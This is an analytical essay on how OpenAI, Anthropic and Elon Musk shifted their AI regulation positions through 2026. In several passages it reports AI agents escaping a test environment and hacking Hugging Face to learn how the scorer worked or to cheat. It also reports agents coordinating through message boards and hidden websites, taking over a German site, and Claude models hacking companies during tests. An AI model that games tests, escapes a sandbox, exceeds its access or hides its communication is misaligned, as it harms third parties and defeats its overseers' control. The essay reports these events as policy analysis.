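The month after the Senate hearing, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act, which was then close to completion. In documents mostly from 2022, before the hearing, the company had urged officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. Around the time of the hearing, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act, but he took this back within days.

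Altman's two positions don't strictly contradict each other. In May 2023, OpenAI wrote that it wanted licensing for systems much more powerful than those on sale, and it compared the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies. The EU's high-risk category would have put duties on products OpenAI was already selling. But a company that wanted credit for supporting regulation without yet having to comply with it would also ask for rules only on more powerful systems.

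In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047 (Jolyen, *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*). It wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle these risks. Wiener answered that the letter did not criticize a single provision of the bill. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and was now opposing actual regulation. OpenAI could fairly reply that Altman had always asked for federal rules.

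That reply doesn't work for March 2025. In its submission for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, so no binding federal rules would have replaced the state ones. Two months later Altman told Senator Ted Cruz that a European-style system of prior government approval would be "disastrous" for America's race with China. In August OpenAI (2025) asked California to accept a federal agreement or the EU's code of practice as compliance with state rules (see section 1).

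OpenAI became more lenient in the two years between the hearings, although AI models improved enormously and capability evidence alone should have made it stricter. The change came after Donald Trump had returned to office promising to remove rules on AI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open model that made American labs look easier to catch. The softening therefore looks like a response to politics and competition, which is a reason not to take the later hardening entirely at face value.

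### The change began before the break-in

OpenAI had begun to move back toward binding rules by May 2026, two months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reported that the industry's push for friendly federal legislation was failing, so Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was running a state-by-state campaign as a backup. Under this plan, which he called "reverse federalism", states would pass similar laws that Congress would later turn into a national standard. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires outside audits as well as the transparency and incident reports that California and New York require. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025 during its legal fight with Elon Musk, said he was pleasantly surprised.

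On June 2 OpenAI published a plan for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Developers would have to submit the most capable models for evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, before public release. They would also have to undergo yearly independent audits, report critical incidents involving deployed models, secure their model weights and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI wanted companies to face enforceable consequences for breaking these rules, and it opposed blanket exemptions from liability.

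CAISI would have no power to block a release, though. It would recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's critical markup of the plan, treats CAISI's inability to block a release as the central question.

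In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published on July 15, Lehane (2026) repeated the call for audits and incident reports but warned states against "mission creep". He meant managing national security risks or carrying out highly technical reviews, which he thought federal experts should do.

NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called Lehane's September post a reversal. It was a reversal of OpenAI's 2025 position, but not of its June position. The change began before the Hugging Face incident, so the incident can't have caused it.

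A better explanation of the June plan is that OpenAI's alternatives had become worse. In early 2025 the likely alternative to a binding federal law was no law, which suited the company. By mid-2026 three states had frontier safety laws, and Trump's order on testing frontier models had led to reviews before officials had finished the framework for them. Lehane complained in July about both "an undefined federal process" and a "patchwork" of state laws. A mandatory evaluation with a deadline, no veto and no competing state rules would be better for OpenAI than either, so its request could have changed even if its interests had not.

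Evidence of growing AI capabilities may also have contributed. OpenAI's June plan described new abilities in hacking and biology, and early signs that AI was speeding up its own development. Anthropic's Mythos had already shown strong hacking skills. But these worries don't explain why OpenAI wanted to deny CAISI a veto, since a government that had found a dangerous model would presumably want to be able to stop it.

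### The break-in and the disclosures

Hugging Face runs a large online library of AI models. Its systems were attacked on July 11–13, about eight weeks before Lehane's September post, and it disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. Lehane's July post came after the attack but before OpenAI reached that conclusion.

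The agents were being tested on their hacking skills in an environment that OpenAI believed was sealed, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and other early reports said they were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later judged that they mainly wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked. By its count, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

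More disclosures followed throughout August and early September:

- In early August OpenAI staff told a security conference that the agents had cooperated with one another through message boards.
- On August 7, about a month before the post, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had reached its highest category of hacking risk. It paused some internal work on the model.
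- On August 26, two weeks before the post, OpenAI and two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the attack.
- Shortly before the post, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned communication earlier in the year. They had also taken over a German website in the spring, which company officials had known about for weeks without making it public, as The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents* recounts.

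On August 21, a month after tracing the attack to its agents, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against in 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this "a surprising 180". SB 53 mostly covers released models, but the July attack involved models still being tested. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the break-in had not triggered any disclosure rule. OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

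### The September 9 post

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", meaning duties that depend on what a model can do. He named common testing and independent assessment, cybersecurity protections, incident reporting, national preparedness, and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable successors). He wanted Congress to act before it adjourned in December, and said OpenAI expected to support bills that materially raised safety standards even if it would have written them differently.

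Most of this was already in the June plan. The changes are in the details.

| | June and July 2026 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Serious incidents involving deployed models | Also break-ins during training or testing, with prompt written notice to the victim |
| Monitoring | Outside assessors examine how labs monitor their models | Developers have a legal duty to monitor models for behavior that violates human intent |
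| State laws | States should match one another and avoid "mission creep"; federal law should then override theirs | States should "raise the bar" until Congress acts; no mention of overriding them |
| Pace of development | Democratic governments should decide it | Governments should set shared safety bars for when development slows or stops |
| Government veto over a release | None | None requested |

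The new reporting and monitoring duties closely fit the July attack. OpenAI also seems to have learned from the attack that its own plan had a gap. The June version covered deployed models, so a repeat of the attack might not have counted as a reportable incident.

Lehane also endorsed four California bills. SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with the independent organizations that would assess and audit AI systems. AB 1864 would require companies that make synthetic DNA, or the machines that produce it, to follow federal screening standards. SB 1119 would require age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers.

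Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and wrote that it now supported them after "reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". He did not say which bills he meant. NDTV reported that OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of the four. Lehane also listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", despite the company's lobbying in 2025.

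The admission is still unusual for a company, because Lehane both mentioned the old position and gave a reason for dropping it. That reason, a jump in capabilities, fits some of the bills better than others. It is a good reason to screen DNA orders and a reasonable one to want competent outside assessors, but it has little to do with parental controls on chatbots. OpenAI had already supported SB 1119 in an August 28 letter to Newsom, where it connected the bill to its earlier work on child safety (OpenAI, 2026).

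OpenAI also gave up very little by endorsing the four bills, which had all passed the legislature already. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day of the post, according to The Standard, or a day earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Of the four, only SB 1119 would put substantial direct duties on OpenAI's products. The request to Congress is better evidence of a change, because a federal law along those lines would bind OpenAI's main business.

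### Explanations of the request

Lehane attributed the change to evidence of what AI can now do. In the post he pointed to Astra, to research showing that AI agents could do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days, and to an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". He also told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, that the company's priorities and urgency were a response to "rapidly advancing capabilities". OpenAI sees its models before anyone else, so it could have good evidence that outsiders lack. Astra's hacking ability and the July attack were also the kind of danger that a rule on monitoring and reporting would address.

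But rapidly advancing capabilities can't be the only cause, because they did not stop Altman from opposing prior approval in 2025. Capabilities may not have become dangerous until 2026, though that would not explain why Altman already wanted licensing in 2023, when models were much weaker.

Damage to OpenAI's reputation is a simpler explanation of the timing. Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, about the August request. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article raises the possibility that the request could help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it favors safety after its models had hacked another company. The Next Web observed more pointedly that OpenAI was asking for a legal duty to report the kind of problem it had just been having.

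OpenAI would probably have asked for binding rules after such an attack whether it was embarrassed or alarmed, so the request doesn't show which it was. Its conduct gives a little more information. It kept the German website incident quiet for weeks while telling California that developers should have to notify victims. This counts against the view that the attack had made it eager for disclosure, although a company may sincerely want a rule because its staff find disclosure difficult without one.

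OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might like a company that looked responsible and faced a single predictable law. But they might equally dislike mandatory rules, because federal requirements could reduce profits by delaying new models, as Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) points out. The offering gives OpenAI a reason to care about its image, but it's unclear whether that would lead the company to ask for binding law, and nobody has produced evidence that it did.

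The most common criticism is that OpenAI wants rules it already meets. The Next Web wrote that a well-resourced frontier lab already does everything on Lehane's list, so the requirements would be easy for OpenAI and expensive for smaller rivals. Critics close to the White House made much the same argument, according to NDTV. Kimura called the possible result a regulatory "moat", though he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument in its 2025 letter to Newsom, when it wanted fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

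Lehane answers that the rules should cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, leaving out startups, small developers and researchers. This is a good answer for small companies, since a startup that fine-tunes someone else's model would have no new duties. But a company trying to catch up with OpenAI would take on the duties as soon as it became a serious competitor. And as Kimura noted, a legislature could later extend the requirements to more companies.

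Lehane also wanted to protect open models. He wrote that frontier safety policy should not "become open-weights policy by another name", because most open models compete on cost, control and speed and are below the frontier. This weakens the charge that OpenAI wanted to use safety rules to suppress competition, although OpenAI has published open models itself and so also benefits from the exemption. Lehane also predicted that open models would increasingly approach today's frontier, which creates some tension in his argument. If the duties really depend on capability, they should also apply to an open model that is dangerous enough, but he did not resolve that case.

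OpenAI had also only recently met these standards itself. In July its monitoring failed to stop hundreds of agents from attacking another company. Only with Astra did OpenAI begin monitoring a model's complete activity and requiring an alignment check before wider internal use. In a statement that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, OpenAI said the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its compliance with existing law was also disputed. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group claimed in February that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI still had a reason to want competitors to face the same costs and delays. That it adopted the safeguards before any law required them also suggests that it thought they were worth having.

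eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* raised the question of whether OpenAI would make its emergency measures permanent in the next version of its safety policy. A legal duty to keep them would remove that choice, which is a reason to take OpenAI's request for binding rules seriously.

The remaining explanation is that Washington was changing. OpenAI's request was lenient in 2025, when the new administration disliked regulation, and strict in the months before an election in which Democrats were likely to do well. VandeHei and Allen described a campaign to get "in sync with the new Washington" and reported that Lehane's team had been stockpiling proposals since August. In *Special Edition*, an earlier essay of advice to candidates, Lehane had written that they knew AI would be on the ballot. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI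 a Makeover to Woo Democrats* had already described an OpenAI policy paper as apparently aimed at the party that might win the midterms.

Lehane denied that he was chasing the moment and said he wanted to inform it. His denial doesn't prove much, but the timing weakens the political explanation. OpenAI had moved away from the administration's position on state laws while Republicans still held the White House and Congress, and Trump will remain in office until 2029, so a company that only followed power would have had reasons to wait.

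Commercial motives seem to best explain the main change, in May and June, because they account for both what OpenAI asked for and what it left out. The July attack best explains the additions on monitoring and incident reporting. The approaching election probably made the company more vocal, and Astra may have made some of its staff more frightened. OpenAI's documents don't show how strong this last effect was, but Pachocki's essay suggests that at least one senior person felt it.

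### What OpenAI has done since

On September 15 Lehane told lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require independent audits of the largest developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the company's first support for a federal audit mandate. It was the first time OpenAI had supported one in a bill before Congress, but the company had proposed such a mandate in June. According to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, OpenAI was also lobbying privately for a national framework while senators negotiated a separate safety bill.

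Other commitments seemed to conflict with OpenAI's call for binding rules. At the end of September its president, Greg Brockman, signed Trump's voluntary safety accord, three weeks after Lehane had written that the situation demanded more than voluntary commitments. OpenAI could sign the accord and still want a law. Brockman and his wife had also given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, and critics asked whether the donation or the call for regulation represented the company's real view. OpenAI answered that the donation was personal. Reuters, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the couple had backed out of giving another $25 million.

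OpenAI used stronger language in November. Lehane promised to push harder in Congress and to propose "speed limits", his name for mandatory safeguards on the most powerful systems. On November 4, the day after Democrats won both chambers, he published an agenda for the 2028 presidential election. According to Jolyen's summary, it includes enforceable safety standards, independent assessments, and mechanisms to restrict or shut down dangerous AI systems. SB 1047 had also required developers to be able to shut their models down. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, questioned the new proposals partly because OpenAI had opposed earlier ones. OpenAI did not comment.

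OpenAI also came to support tighter limits on selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Members of Congress wanted to attach three such bills to the annual defense bill. OpenAI argued that a lead in chips would let American labs develop AI at a more careful pace. The argument is reasonable, but the bills would restrict OpenAI's Chinese competitors and the companies that sell to them, so OpenAI's support for the bills is weak evidence of which limits it would accept for itself.

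As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act covered developers training models with more than 10^26 operations and would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. That matched OpenAI's June plan for a single national rulebook. On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, released a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure about recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

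The new version therefore contains more of what Lehane asked for in September and less of what OpenAI asked for in June. OpenAI does not appear to have taken a public position on it by the start of December, or to have openly fought any other AI safety bill that autumn. Supporting the new version would require the company to accept that California could keep adding requirements after Congress had acted.

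## Why did Anthropic and Elon Musk change what they asked for?

Dario Amodei and Elon Musk both left OpenAI and now run companies that compete with it. Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman in 2015 and left its board in 2018. Amodei oversaw its research until he and six colleagues left and started Anthropic in 2021, partly because they doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely. Musk had warned about AI since 2014 and Amodei had worked on its risks since 2016, so both were worried about AI before they had a competitor they might want to slow down. Anthropic now asks for stricter laws than OpenAI does, but it has weakened its best-known promise about its own conduct. Musk has at times supported AI rules and at times opposed them, and has rarely explained why.

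### Anthropic's requests to lawmakers

In July 2023, two months after Altman asked for licensing, Amodei told the Senate Judiciary Committee that people could misuse AI on a grand scale, especially in biology. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative that is hostile to him, recounts that he recommended a "testing and auditing regime" for new models. He compared future models to cars and airplanes, which are useful but can kill people if designed badly.

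In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to California's legislature that it would support SB 1047, an AI safety bill, only if lawmakers amended it. It wanted the state to punish companies mainly after a disaster instead of policing their safety plans in advance, and to drop a planned new agency. Lawmakers made several of the changes Anthropic had asked for. In August its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill concerning.

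The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety records, counts the second letter as cautious support, though it was less than an endorsement. By then Anthropic had also helped weaken the part of the bill closest to Amodei's 2023 proposal that the government check models before they could do harm.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei explained why Anthropic had at first asked only for transparency. Nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how to test for them, he wrote, so an early law might have created "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and missed the real dangers. This is a sensible reason, and in 2023 he had asked Congress to fund research on measuring risks. But he had also recommended mandatory tests that year, so his later account makes Anthropic's position look more consistent than it was.

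In June 2025 Republicans in Congress were trying to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei called this "far too blunt an instrument" in the *New York Times*, as CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported. He proposed a federal law that would make developers of powerful models publish their testing policies and the steps they took before release. He said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did this but might lose the incentive as their models became more powerful. He was willing to let the federal law replace state laws once it was in force.

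Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, disliked that last concession. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, they warned that a weak federal law written to suit the industry could do as much harm as no law if it also stopped states from going further. They compared it to Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support and made audits optional while campaigners were asking for a ban on police use.

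Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, though it said federal rules would be better than a "patchwork" of state rules. Amodei had taken much the same position in June, when he preferred a federal law and objected only to blocking the states while there was none. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless describes the September position as a departure from Anthropic's earlier support for state action. OpenAI, Google and Meta were all asking for federal preemption in 2025, so Anthropic was opposing both its main competitors and the White House.

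In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. Leading the Future, which Greg Brockman helped fund, was spending against such candidates.

In the June 2026 essay, Amodei went beyond transparency and called for a qualified third party to test every model above a certain level of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The evaluators could work for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration or for private bodies that the government authorized and inspected.

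The main reason Amodei gave was the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. The timing fits, as does the inclusion of cyberattacks among the four risks. Mythos is weaker evidence for the other three, and Amodei wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. He therefore asked for binding rules on four dangers after seeing clear proof of one, which went further than the evidence alone required. This is easier to understand if he already believed in the other dangers and had been waiting until other people would listen. He says almost exactly this in the essay, writing that transparency laws "have felt like all that was possible".

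Amodei also listed New York's RAISE Act among the laws Anthropic had supported in 2025. Anthropic did eventually back the act, but Amodei didn't mention that Jack Clark, the co-founder who leads its policy work, had criticized an earlier version in mid-2025. Lehane similarly left out OpenAI's lobbying when he listed SB 53.

### The pause commitment

Anthropic loosened its promises about its own conduct while its requests to lawmakers became stricter. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for germs. Each level described what a model might be able to do and the safeguards it would then need. The third level covered models that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and it required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. If a model was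 about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models, or to delay release, until they were.

Anthropic never announced a pause under this rule. In May 2025 it applied the third level's safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It had already added a footnote in October 2024 that would let it lower its safeguards if another company was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

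Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, replaced the promise to pause with published Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's safety goals, and Risk Reports, which regularly assess the dangers of its models. The new policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now says it would delay development if it both led the field by a significant margin and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

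Anthropic cited competition as its reason. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone, and that promises made by one company alone no longer made sense if its competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also wrote in the policy that if careful developers pause, the least careful ones will set the pace.

The argument is serious, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, when it already had strong competitors. By 2026 its models were closer to the thresholds, and some of the safeguards for higher levels, especially those against theft by foreign governments, had turned out to be very hard for one company to build. Anthropic gave up the promise when keeping it became likely to require a sacrifice. Either commercial pressure or a sincere belief that pausing alone would be useless could explain this.

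The way Anthropic complied with SB 53 is a related reason for doubt. The law holds developers to their own published frameworks, but according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the document with legal force is not the one it presents as its real plan. Other companies could do the same.

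### A slower pace

Within four months, Anthropic returned to the idea of slowing down, on the condition that others did too. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote on its website that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its systems, and that AI might soon design its own successors. They suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly prove that they had stopped. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

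On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made a more definite proposal: companies must improve AI more slowly. Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents could do together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

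Amodei's plan had three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work permanently inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, and check whether it follows its stated safety practices in training as well as at release.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.
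3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wanted laws, but he thought companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that it could not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

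He also wrote that he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models give researchers plenty of misbehavior to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a better explanation than most companies give for a change because it states a testable condition. But it also supports a longer slowdown than he has proposed. If a year of study is so valuable, a pause that all the main developers observed should be more valuable still, yet he continues to call a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

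thezvi asks him to settle this by saying whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. If he would, his objection is a practical one about China and verification. If he wouldn't, he must think that the benefits of going on outweigh a danger he describes as possibly catastrophic. Amodei says he believes that people can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise, but he has not said what would change his mind.

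The July attack was OpenAI's, but Anthropic had incidents too. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that some Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, and that Anthropic disclosed another case the week before the essay. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, which had investigated the attack on Hugging Face, assess its models and safety practices. thezvi praises the commitment but thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

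### The share listing and the second essay

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, between Amodei's two essays. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the company raised more than $107 billion, including private sales of shares to companies such as Google and Microsoft, in the largest public offering in history. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that the seven founders' combined stake was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price.

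Eleven days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a federal law on companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives a detailed account of them:

- Companies assess a model's risks when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally, as well as before they release it, and they publish serious incidents.
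- A government agency or an approved third party tests and audits the models. Officials can stop a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk is unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators get access close to an employee's.
- A company waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one, and officials can extend the wait.
- Models that reach a given level of capability must meet matching safety standards, or officials can halt their training or release.

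The largest change since June is that the new proposal would let officials intervene before a model reaches the public. The June proposal covered release, whereas the new one also covers training and use inside the company, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running. The waiting period addresses the other fear in the September essay, that AI would improve itself faster than people could follow.

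Amodei also changed his view of preemption. In 2025 he had been willing to let a federal standard replace state laws, but he now wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even if they had obeyed every AI rule. These positions were less politically damaging than they would have been a year earlier, because Democrats had just won the House and, on the day Anthropic listed its shares, Lori Trahan had published her plan to let stronger state laws stand.

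Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. For its next model, it postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not good enough by then. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving over 100 more. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and began trying out a 14-day wait before using a new model to build better ones.

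The 14-day wait probably delays research only slightly, because researchers can still use the previous model in the meantime. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If the old model makes research 1.7 times as fast and the new one makes it twice as fast (illustrative figures), each day of waiting loses 15% of a day's progress, so 14 days lose about two. Even the proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would lose only 9 to 14. The loss would be greater after a larger jump between models, and those are the jumps Amodei worries about. He says the purpose is to give people time to study a model before it starts work on the next one, and a rule that delays research only slightly can still do that.

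The postponed training run was a bigger sacrifice, but outsiders can't easily tell how big. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical post by a software engineer, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. According to the post, Anthropic disclosed the delay in its October prospectus as a risk to investors, then presented it as safety leadership after the listing. The engineer accepts that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Despite the delay, Anthropic released new versions of its two strongest models ten days before the listing.

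Investors don't seem to have seen the delay as a serious loss, since shares were up about 8% early on the day of the second essay. The rise can't be credited to the essay, though, because an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy.

The listing also changed the pressures on the company. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the founders hold 50.1% of the vote and that a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't vote to end the delay or to enforce it. Money constrains Anthropic more than votes do. It had promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $70 billion due within 12 months. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. It can afford to start a training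 run six weeks late, but would find it very hard to survive a pause of a year or more.

### Whether the rules would favor Anthropic

People have accused Anthropic of wanting rules that suit itself since well before the listing. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Amodei answered that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to hurt them, and that SB 53 exempted smaller companies from its heavier duties. Asked about the charge of "safety theater" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he said that people could already check some of Anthropic's claims and that others would depend on the future.

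After the September essay, The American Conservative argued that pacing would create a cartel, because established companies can afford regulation and new ones can't. It added that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to companies like Anthropic. Amodei's answer about startups, like Lehane's, does not help a company that tries to catch up with the leaders.

The same article questions the evaluators' independence. It says METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The connection is distant, and METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The article also claims that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If so, that arrangement is more worrying, because a reviewer with so much money at stake has a reason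 to be lenient.

Other critics think Amodei's rules would be too weak. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed with him that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom. But it pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quoted Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

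The two complaints are compatible, since a rule that the leading company already meets can be too weak to make it safer and still burden a newcomer. The requirement for embedded evaluators may have both faults. But a government power to stop training or release would first affect the company with the most dangerous model, which for much of 2026 was Anthropic. The company whose models help its researchers most would also lose the most from a waiting period. The wait would do less to change which company leads, because rivals with strong models would have to wait too. On balance, Anthropic's requests since June look less self-serving than OpenAI's plan of the same month, which would have overridden state laws and let OpenAI decide on its own releases.

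### Musk's record

Musk began asking for AI regulation nearly a decade before he had an AI company of his own. In October 2014 he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably the biggest threat to human existence and that there should perhaps be some national or international oversight. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US governors that regulators usually act only after a disaster, and that with AI this would be too late. He wanted an agency to study the technology first and then make rules. He had co-founded OpenAI by then, but it sold nothing, so he had little commercial reason to say this.

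In March 2023 Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI, his AI company, earlier that month. A pause would have kept OpenAI from training a more powerful model while xAI hired staff and bought chips, and xAI had no large model in training to interrupt. His earlier warnings make it likely that he meant what he signed, but signing would have served xAI's interests even if he didn't.

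Musk's support for SB 1047 in August 2024 is better evidence that he believed in regulating AI. He called it "a tough call" on X but wrote that California should probably pass the bill. xAI had just released a new model and was building one of the world's largest computing clusters, so the law would probably have covered its next models. Musk did have a motive to annoy OpenAI, which opposed the bill and which he had sued that month, but he could have done that without backing a law likely to apply to his own company.

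Musk's companies then began to fight particular rules. In July 2025 xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI but refused to sign the other two, on transparency and copyright. In December it sued California over a law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. In 2026 it sued Colorado over the state's AI Act, which aimed to stop AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department also sued, and Colorado replaced the law with a milder one in May before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

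These suits are consistent with Musk's earlier views. He had asked for oversight because AI might endanger humanity, and someone with that worry can reasonably consider laws about discrimination or training data a nuisance. The choice of only the safety chapter fits this reading well. The suits also served xAI's interests, and the one in Colorado matched the Trump administration's campaign against state laws.

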